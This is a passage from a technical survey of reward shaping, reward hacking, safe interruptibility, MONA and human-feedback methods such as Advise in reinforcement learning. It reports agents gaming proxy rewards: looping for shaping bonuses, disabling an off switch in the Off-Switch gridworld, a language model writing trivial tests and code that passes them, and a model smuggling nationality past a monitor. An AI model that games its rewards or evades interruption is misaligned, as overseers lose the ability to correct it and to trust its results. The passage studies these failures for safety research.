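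In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so a loop of the two earns 1. Without discounting, any plan that reaches the goal is worse than the same plan with one more loop before the end.

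Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus must have to rule this out. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and pays the following for a move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Consider a loop that starts at state 0, passes through states 1 and 2, and returns to state 0. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to

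[φ(1) − φ(0)] + [φ(2) − φ(1)] + [φ(0) − φ(2)] = 0.

Without discounting, each potential in a loop is added once and subtracted once, so a loop of any length earns no net bonus. With discounting, the bonuses along a path of n steps add up to γⁿφ(last state) − φ(first state). The first term shrinks to zero if the agent never stops, and it is zero at the goal if the designer sets the goal's potential to zero. The total bonus is therefore −φ(first state) for every policy, and the ranking of policies does not change.

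The agent described earlier, which earned more by stepping back and forth in the lava grid than by walking three moves to the goal, shows the effect. Suppose the designer replaces its bonus of 0.5 for each step forward with a potential for each cell of −0.5 for every move between that cell and the goal. Both plans now collect a total bonus of 1.5. Walking to the goal also earns the real reward, worth 0.81 after discounting, which brings its total to 2.31. A single step forward and back still yields a bonus of 0.285, but it delays the remaining bonus of 1.5 by two steps, which lowers the value of that remaining bonus by exactly 0.285.

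The bonus lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, φ(s), so the best action stays the best and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Abel and colleagues note that, for a Q-learner, potential-based shaping is equivalent under some assumptions to starting with different Q-values. The guidance then acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential-based shaping as the only addition to the reward that preserves the best policies whatever the environment's dynamics. It proves that this remains true even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the dynamics.

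### Why people's feedback rarely has this form

To give feedback of this form, a person would have to take back, on every retreat, the reward they gave for the advance. People tend to judge each action on its own instead. Someone who watches the agent step out of cell 33, next to the lava, may well praise it. If the agent goes back in and steps out again, the second escape looks as praiseworthy as the first. For the praise to cancel, the person would have to punish every entry into cell 33, including entries on the best route to the goal. Human teachers have created such reward loops in experiments.

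An inexact match can still help. If the person takes away 0.5 for every step back in the earlier example, dithering forever is worth only 0.26, far less than walking to the goal. Changing standards do not by themselves break the guarantee, because later work, reviewed in *Calculus on MDPs*, extends it to potentials that depend on time and action as well as state. The guarantee fails when the person gives praise that no potential could produce.

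A system can also do the conversion for the person by learning a second value function from their raw feedback and using its current estimates as the potential. The agent then gains nothing by going in loops, but the person can no longer change what the agent ends up doing. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behavior is best under the environment's reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the reward ignores a rug on the floor, no potential will make the agent avoid the rug for good.

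### When a proxy reward can be gamed

Usually the reward is a proxy, a stand-in for what the person wants that somebody wrote by hand or a system learned from feedback. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a policy by the proxy could make it worse by the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

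J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward to expect from a policy.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

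These verdicts assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random whether to clean, the attic-and-bedroom proxy becomes hackable, though it was safe before. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

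Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, if the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same. This remains true even if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

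They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend treating them as a way to find a policy that people then test before using. The theorem shows that a bad trade exists, but not that training will find it. They point out that a dishwashing robot's proxy would rank solving climate change below cleaning plates, but no robot is likely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. To indicate how often proxies fail in practice, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Deployed language models have also exploited their rewards.

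Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), consider the definition far too restrictive. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and say that hacking occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic is hacking its reward only if it does less useful cleaning than the reference robot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this weaker definition to prove that the reward functions its method repairs are not hackable. A method can meet this guarantee, but the guarantee is only as good as the reference policy.

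### What one blocked step teaches

An override involves no reward of its own, so it may seem to leave nothing to exploit. What the agent learns from it depends on what the system writes down. Suppose the agent in cell 33 proposes to step right, into the lava, and the person replaces this with a step up to cell 34. All Q-values in cell 33 are zero, the best value in cell 34 is 0.8, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Three logging rules lead to three different updates:

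| Logging rule | Update | New value of right | New value of up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Credit the executed action | 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Block the step and return a penalty | 0.5 × (−200 + 0.9 × 0) | −100 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the agent learns to step towards the lava. While the person is supervising, proposing to go right leads to cell 34, so with repetition its value settles at 0.72, the same as the value of going up. The agent has no reason to change until the person leaves, when it falls into the lava.

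Under the second rule, the agent learns something true about going up and nothing about going right. The third rule, described earlier and due to Abel and colleagues, keeps the agent in cell 33 and reports a fall. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the person's interventions as well as the lava. In the grid, avoiding one is the same as avoiding the other, but the two differ if the agent can affect the person's ability to intervene.

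### Which learners take overrides into account

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalizes this problem as the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary model P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this is simply the probability that the policy gives to a. P_A can represent a person who blocks certain actions, a worn motor, or damage that makes the agent's movements erratic. Because it may depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

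Langlois and Everitt use the second logging rule and compare four learners. Three of them estimate Q-values, and they differ in what they assume about the next step:

- Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value if the agent takes the best next action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the same formula, but a′ is the action that takes place after any override.

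Evolution strategies do without Q-values. They try out variations of a whole policy and favour those that earn the most.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided that every action keeps being tried in every state. Their update formulas contain nothing about the person who intervenes, so these learners have no incentive to avoid overrides. Empirical Sarsa takes into account overrides at later steps but not at the current one. In some environments its equations have no solution, and it may never converge. Evolution strategies take into account everything that affects the total reward, including overrides.

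*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example of a learner avoiding interruption. In the first state, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step, or get a reward of 1 by moving to a second state that also gives 1 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. Now suppose a person interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time, and an interrupted step gives no reward. Moving is then worth at most 1.75. A Q-learner still moves, but a learner that takes account of the interruptions stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

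Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if the effect of interruptions on its choices fades with time, so that it eventually acts as though nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa lacks it. They repair Sarsa with a change that Langlois and Everitt later called virtual Sarsa. They also prove that a weaker version of the property holds for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This result counts against the idea that any sufficiently capable reward-maximiser must come to resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear how to get the same property in methods that adjust a policy directly.

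### Indifference to overrides and to damage

The same indifference can be harmful. Langlois and Everitt trained the four learners on two small grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In Off-Switch, the shorter route to the goal goes through a corridor where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the attempt, with a reward of −1 per step. It can instead take a longer route past a button that disables the interruption. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent often moves at random and has trouble reaching the goal.

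Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The learner cannot distinguish a person replacing its action from a drink scrambling it, so it takes both into account or neither. The least consistent result was virtual Sarsa's in Off-Switch, where individual runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt suspect that the fixed learning rate made training unstable.

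The logging rule can solve this problem. If the system credits the executed action after an override but the proposed action after the agent drinks whisky, a Q-learner ignores the overrides and learns that whisky makes its steps go astray. The designer has to know in advance which changes come from supervision and which from damage, and the change must depend only on what the agent's policy would do in the current state. For a robot with a person at the controls, the first condition seems easy to meet because the controls can mark each takeover, but a failing motor doesn't produce a similar signal.

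In a third test, where the reward had a flaw, some learners adapted to supervision and earned more than those that ignored it. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless consider the learners that ignored supervision arguably preferable, because they kept trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor could see that the reward needed fixing. Such learners may therefore be more useful for auditing.

### The premise that every action keeps being tried

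The convergence proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state again and again. Proposing an action doesn't meet this requirement if the action is always blocked. In the lava grid, if the person always replaces the step to the right with another action and the system credits the outcome to the executed action, the value of stepping right stays at its initial value.

Whether this matters depends on the starting value. Suppose every step gives a reward of -1, as in Leike and colleagues' grids, and all values start at zero. Before the agent finds the goal, the value of each action it carries out falls below zero, so the blocked step, still at zero, looks best. The agent will propose that step at every visit while the person is there to block it, and will take it when they leave. The agent is indifferent to overrides, as promised, but has not learned to avoid the step they blocked.

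Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent disregard some interruptions. The probability that it obeys starts below 1 and approaches 1 slowly, for instance as 1 − 1/log t after t steps, while the rate of random exploration falls as 1/log t. After a million steps the agent obeys about 93% of interruptions. In cell 33, it would explore by stepping right and get past the block on roughly one visit in 760. This matters very little in a simulation, but with a real robot, somebody has to accept an occasional fall into the lava for the proof to apply.

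In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out that such schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that practical systems could move faster. They also show that a group of safely interruptible learners may not be safely interruptible as a whole. With two self-driving cars on a narrow road, interrupting the first car changes what the second experiences, and the second may learn from those interruptions. When each agent observes only its own actions, they restore the guarantee by giving the agents a signal that marks interruptions and removing the affected experience from training. The proof then depends on a reliable record of which agents were interrupted and when.

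A penalty removes the need to carry out the dangerous step, but it makes the reward depend on the override again, so the proofs of indifference no longer apply. No rule of the three produces a learner that does all three things the designer wants, which are to ignore the person, learn which steps are dangerous, and never take one.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

Loops and resistance to overrides both arise because the agent accepts a worse step now to set up a better reward later. One response is to stop rewarding the agent for what happens later and have a person judge each step by how promising it looks.

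Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 for agents whose actions can interfere with the feedback they receive. At each step the system draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and a person judges the other. Suppose one action corrupts the feedback so that every judgement reads +10. In ordinary training, an agent that takes this action receives +10 for it and learns to take it more often. With decoupling, the +10 goes to whichever action the person was judging. Each action receives it as often as the policy picks that action, and on average the resulting policy changes cancel out. This works only if the corruption does not depend on which action the person is judging. It also requires the person to evaluate actions they never see carried out.

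Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a simpler approach with a similar aim. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A MONA learner ignores future rewards and chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The system sets the discount factor to zero, so any planning has to come from the overseer.

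This removes the loop from the dithering example without using potentials. Stepping back benefits the learner there only because it allows another step forward, so a learner that gains nothing from the next step has no reason to step back. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of behaviour a multi-step reward hack because getting the undeserved reward takes at least two steps. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the present step look better to the overseer than it is.

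Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both methods and changing only how far ahead the learner looked.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on good tests it had never seen. The set-up is somewhat artificial, since the prompt described the model as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

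In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary learner scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, although its rewritten texts hardly ever triggered a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA learner scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and the change had no effect on it. The monitor may have mattered less than these results suggest, because they were much the same in one run where the experimenters accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality.

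The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that ended the task once it saw a box go in. Learners that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, while the MONA learner pushed in one. Here Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval by adding noise. With more noise, the learner had to look further ahead to finish the task at all, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the hack.

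The approval has to be a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a variant, which they describe as related to decoupled approval, that instead computed the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring the decision. The learner again found a way to pass on the nationality. It no longer had a reason to cooperate with its own later self, but it was still rewarded for influencing the copy because its reward depended on the copy's decision.

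MONA lowers performance almost by definition, since a learner that ignores future rewards collects fewer of them. It will not discover good plans whose value its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first thought was a blunder. A person or a trained model also has to supply approval for each step. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

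The method also doesn't help against hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. Similarly, a chatbot could still flatter its users. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite remedy for flattery, which is to show the overseer a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate it. This hindsight makes it harder for an agent to win approval with a step that merely sounds good. If the overseer relies on foresight instead, the agent gains nothing by arranging the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight for agents more capable than their overseers, because people can check a single step more easily than a long plan. That argument requires the designer to divide each task separately into steps small enough for a person to judge.

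Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Ngo (2020) the older objection that a system trained step by step may still learn to pursue longer plans. They accept that MONA removes only the incentive that training would otherwise provide. If a model's tendency to exploit its rewards comes from another source, such as earlier training, short-sighted optimisation is not guaranteed to remove it.

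## Simulated teachers who advise single actions

Proofs can establish limits on what guidance can do, but measuring how much it helps on a particular task takes experiments, and experiments with people are slow. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) needed about 8 minutes of a trainer's time for each run of one simple task and 15 for another. They did only three runs per condition, too few to show statistical significance. Doing 500 runs of the quicker task would take about 67 hours.

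Many researchers replace the human teacher with a program given the best action for every state. The experimenter can then set consistency (C, how often feedback is correct) and likelihood (L, how often the program gives feedback). This works only on tasks small enough for someone to know the best action in every state. The program's mistakes are also random, whereas a person's often have a pattern.

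### Eight ways to use a recorded teacher

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, used fixed predictors of human feedback as teachers for a Sarsa learner. The predictors came from earlier work in which 19 people trained agents with TAMER, a system that learns to predict a trainer's positive and negative feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone used the predictors from two of these trainers, one of roughly average quality and the best one. The task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The learner loses 1 point per time step.

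In the table, H(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in state s. The weights w and p shrink by 2% after every episode, and c stays fixed. The last column compares the total reward over 500 episodes with that of the best unguided Sarsa learner, for the better of two ways of setting the initial Q-values.

| Method | What changes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Reward becomes R(s, a) + w·H(s, a) | Better |
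| 2. Extra input | H(s, a) joins the features used to predict Q-values | Worse |
| 3. Starting values | Q-values start out close to c·H(s, a) | Not consistently better |
| 4. Q augmentation | Q(s, a) + c·H(s, a) replaces Q(s, a) in choices and updates | Better |
| 5. Extra action | The agent can choose "do what H favours" | Better with one teacher, much worse with the other |
| 6. Action biasing | The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w·H(s, a), and updates stay as they were | Best |
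| 7. Control sharing | With probability p the agent takes the action with the highest H(s, a), and otherwise chooses as usual | Second best |
| 8. Potential | Reward gains c times the change in φ(s), the highest H(s, a) in each state | Little effect |

The two best methods change only which action the agent takes. The lava grid shows why this might matter. Suppose H is −1 for the step from cell 33 into the lava, and w is 10. Action biasing lowers that step's score by 10 before the agent has tried it, whereas reward shaping gives the agent the −10 only after it has stepped into the lava.

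The weak result for the potential is more surprising, because potential-based shaping is the form that cannot change the best policy. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback mostly compares the actions available in a state and contains little information about which states are good. The potential discards that comparison.

Starting Q-values also mattered. Sarsa without a teacher did best when they were too high, because it then tried everything. Guided learners, however, almost always did better when the values started low. Values that start too high fall as the agent tries each action, so the actions the teacher favours soon look worse than untried ones. The same effect made a permanently blocked step look attractive in the earlier example of overrides.

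In 2012, Knox and Stone retested methods 1, 4, 6 and 7 and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the new task, even at the best weight they tried. They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it alters the Q-value updates.

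A trainer could also step in while the agent was already learning from reward. The system gave the trainer's feedback more weight in situations like those the trainer had recently judged, and let that weight fade elsewhere. Guided agents did better than unguided ones, though each condition had only three runs.

### How Advise turns labels into probabilities

In each of the eight methods, somebody has to set how strongly the feedback influences the agent. In reward shaping and action biasing, for example, this means choosing how many units of reward a "right" label is worth. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed the Advise algorithm, which treats each label as evidence about which action is best.

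Suppose the teacher has called an action "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is C^r · (1 − C)^w. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)^r · C^w. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w.

Only the difference Δ between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so 12 "right" and 10 "wrong" labels count the same as 2 "right" and none "wrong". With Δ = 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94 for a teacher with C = 0.8, but only 0.60 for a teacher with C = 0.55. The second teacher needs a lead of 14 to reach 0.94. For a good action, the second teacher needs about 140 labels on average to build that lead, while the first needs 3 or 4 to build a lead of 2.

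Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has only one best action. A "right" for one action is now also evidence against the others, and the probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

C^Δ(a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

After rescaling, each "right" multiplies an action's weight by C / (1 − C), which is 4 at C = 0.8, and each "wrong" divides it by the same factor.

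The last step is to multiply these probabilities by the agent's own and rescale, as in the earlier example of advice. In cell 33, the agent gave 0.4 to stepping right, into the lava, and 0.2 to each other direction. Suppose it once went up and a teacher with C = 0.8 called that move correct. The products are proportional to 0.8 for up, 0.4 for right and 0.2 for each of the others, so the agent now goes up with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.25. If the teacher approves the move up a second time, these probabilities become 0.8 and 0.1.

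The agent's own probabilities come from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q-value instead of one estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action and counts how often each action has the highest one. At first the counts are nearly even, so the teacher's labels determine the choice. As the agent gains experience, one action has the highest value in almost every draw, and the labels must favor another action by a wide margin to overrule it. The method therefore needs no separate weight to balance the teacher's advice against the agent's experience.

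### Advise against three rivals

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, on a 5×5 grid, the agent had to eat two pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4×4 grid, it had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, and lost 500 for losing and 1 for each step. A person had marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program used these marks to give labels. Where several actions were equally good, the experimenters took 10 points off all but one to fit the assumption of a single best action.

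They compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping over 300 episodes, and averaged the learning curves over 500 runs. The scores below measure total reward as a share of the maximum possible, relative to the unguided learner. Zero means the guidance did not help, and a negative score means it did harm. The condition labels are from the published table.

| Condition | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
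|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
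| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The names of the two middle conditions do not match their numbers. A teacher with L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 is never wrong but rarely speaks, which is what the text and graphs call reduced frequency. A shorter version of the study, also by Griffith and colleagues, has the same mismatch. It is therefore unclear whether control sharing scored −2.87 with a reliable teacher who rarely spoke or with one who spoke often but was barely better than chance.

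The second reading seems more likely, because Griffith and colleagues cite that column as their most extreme case of reduced consistency. Advise also gained nothing there, as expected from labels that convey less than 0.01 bits each. However, in the NeurIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping*, a reviewer of the submitted draft calls the second column "Reduced Feedback", so the error may be in the names.

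Under either reading, Advise had the highest score in six of the eight comparisons and never fell noticeably below the unguided learner. Control sharing fell noticeably below the unguided learner in three, probably because of its settings. In this version, one label gave the feedback complete control over a state, and that control decreased by only 0.001 per time step, so the feedback still determined half of the choices five hundred steps later. Knox and Stone had ranked control sharing second, but their teacher was a finished predictor based on a whole training session, so a single mistaken label could not have this effect.

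Reward shaping led to the loops described earlier. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in a loop whenever a label was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, it stepped back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came close.

The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because the experimenters gave Advise the true value of C in every condition but tuned its rivals for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. To check how much this mattered, they varied the size of the reward in action biasing. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points per label worked well with moderate feedback. At C = 0.55, the same reward pushed performance far below the unguided learner's, and ignoring the feedback worked best. The rivals might therefore have done better with the right settings, but choosing those settings also requires a good idea of how reliable the teacher is.

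Task size had a similar effect. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6×6 grid with four cars and 33,360 states, and trained for 50,000 episodes with moderate feedback. Advise still helped, while the other three methods had almost no effect. The influence of feedback in those methods fades at a fixed rate, so in a large world it has faded before the agent has learned much. Advise's parameter C depends only on the teacher, so it needed no adjustment.

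### One kind of label, four uses

All four methods in this study received the same "right" and "wrong" labels, always after the agent had acted, so the study compares ways of using evaluative feedback. It does not show that suggesting an action works better than judging one, because no teacher in it suggested actions.

Later papers blur this distinction. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) describes policy shaping as a trainer proposing the next action. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) also uses the term for recommendations about what to do next. Readers who follow these descriptions could take the table above as evidence for action advice.

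In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) distinguish feedback from advice given before the action. They point out that a policy built from feedback improves slowly and can't stop the agent from making a mistake the first time. They keep the multiplication from Advise but apply it to advice given before the action. They also adapt it to policy-gradient learners, which adjust action probabilities directly and normally go wrong if something else alters their choices. To prevent this, they include the multiplication in the policy being trained, so that the learner's updates account for the advice.

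Their analysis implies that when advice gives probability 1 to a single action, as an override does, the learner's preferences have no effect on which action is taken, and its update in that state is exactly zero. A backup program that always turns a robot away from the edge of a table therefore keeps the robot safe but teaches it nothing about edges. If the advice leaves some probability for other actions, the learner can still learn, and it can ignore the advice if the advice is bad.

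### What Advise takes for granted

Advise requires a value for C, the teacher's reliability, which has to be estimated for a human teacher. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates with a teacher whose true C was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. They warn that overestimates can lead to a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare, and recommend using the closest overestimate of the true C.

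Two later papers, *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) and *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), estimate C during training, separately for each of several trainers. The 2019 method repeatedly uses its current estimates of C to infer which actions are probably good, then re-estimates C from how often each trainer was right about those actions. This helps when one trainer is careless, but if all the trainers share a misunderstanding, their agreement will make the estimates of C too high.

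The assumption that errors are independent is harder to fix. One reviewer gave the example of teaching a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise treats these changes as inconsistent feedback. If the trainer said "right" ten times when the rat approached the chain, they have to say "wrong" ten times to cancel those labels. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels only guide exploration, and that what the agent learns from reward should remain once the labels stop.

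Another reviewer objected that counting "right" and "wrong" labels already turns them into values, which Advise is meant to avoid. Δ is a number, but Advise uses it only to calculate a probability and never adds it to a Q-value, so nobody has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. Advise needs a value for C instead, which can at least be measured.

The same reviewer questioned whether the improvement justified so much feedback, since a teacher who knows the best action in every state could demonstrate the task instead and give the agent a much better start. Griffith and colleagues answered that judging a step can be easier than performing the whole task, and that people may not know what to do in every state. Experiments with a simulated teacher that always knows the best action cannot test either claim.

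### Storing advice and letting it fade

Most of these systems prompt the teacher for the same advice each time the agent returns to a state. Bignold and colleagues let the agent store advice and reuse it. In Mountain Car, which they divided into 400 states, the agent at first followed stored advice 80% of the time and otherwise chose its own action. The 80% rate fell by 5% with each episode.

The fading was essential. With suggestions that were right 95% of the time, an agent that always followed its stored advice did very well in the first few episodes, but got worse as wrong suggestions accumulated, until the car could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill. The agent whose reliance on advice faded kept improving.

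Fading out the advice works because a suggestion changes what the agent does but not how it scores the result. The agent updates the Q-value of the action it took, so following bad advice gives it accurate evidence that the advice was bad, which it can use once it stops following the advice. Stored evaluations, by contrast, change the reward, which distorts the Q-values for a while, but the distortion wears off as the agent keeps learning without them.

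*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) uses the same idea to guarantee that advice of any quality leaves the best policy unchanged. Its algorithm adds a learned score for the advice to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action, and reduces the weight of that score to zero before training ends. The guarantee applies only to the final policy and does not limit how much harm bad advice can do during training.

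Bignold and colleagues took the accuracy and availability of their "realistic" simulated teachers from an earlier trial with people, and halved both for their "pessimistic" ones. The results depended on what the teacher provided:

| Guidance | Accuracy | Used once | Stored and fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 48% | Solved the task, but not optimally | Faster than no teacher |
| Evaluations | 24% | Never solved the task | Never solved the task |
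| Suggestions | 95% | Faster than no teacher | Almost immediate success |
| Suggestions | 47% | Better than storing | Worse than using once |

Surprisingly, the agent in the first row benefited from evaluations that were right only 48% of the time. Such labels contain almost no information, and Advise would give them almost no weight. The experiment did not include a teacher who labelled actions at random, so it is unclear whether the evaluations helped through their content or through a side effect, such as making the agent explore differently. Storing suggestions of about the same accuracy did harm, because the agent kept repeating the wrong action.

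Storing advice greatly reduced how often the teacher had to respond. For the realistic teachers, evaluations fell from 486,503 to 117 and suggestions from 134,590 to 255. Much of this reduction follows from the design, since the simulated teacher never commented on the same case twice. The agent therefore gets only one opinion on each case and has to rely on forgetting to correct mistakes, whereas Advise corrects them by collecting more labels.

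Rules reduced the effort further. A teacher can say "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", and the agent applies this in every state that fits. Two rules worked as well as 254 separate suggestions in Mountain Car and 232 in a simulated car. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people take to write a rule, which surely takes longer than pressing a button. A rule can also spread a mistake. When the teacher's advice covered only the bottom of the valley, both rules and the equivalent suggestions left the agent worse off than having no teacher, probably because the advice faded too slowly.

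The rules are easier to audit than the record in Advise, which needs to keep only a count for each action. When the teacher disagrees with the agent's next action, the system shows them the current state beside the state that prompted the existing rule. The teacher then names a difference between the two, which becomes the condition of a new rule. The system stores each rule with the case that led to it, so a later reader can see what the teacher said and what they were looking at.

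### Advice with a stated degree of doubt

The studies above use one number for the teacher's reliability throughout a task, but people know some parts of a task better than others. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let advisers attach a degree of uncertainty to each piece of advice. They argue that a plain probability cannot express this uncertainty, because someone who knows nothing about a statement would have to call it 50% likely. In a grid with four directions, giving one direction 50% recommends it, because an adviser with no preference would give each direction 25%.

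They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, adding up to 1. Someone who thinks a cell is as good as possible but is only half sure has b = 0.5, d = 0 and u = 0.5. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, from 2025, combines such opinions with the agent's policy before training starts. If the agent would step into that cell with probability p, its fusion formula simplifies to

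new odds = p / (1 − p) × (1 − d) / (1 − b).

The half-sure adviser doubles the odds of the direction it recommends, which raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.4. The system then rescales the probabilities of all four directions to add up to 1, which lowers the 0.4 to 0.35.

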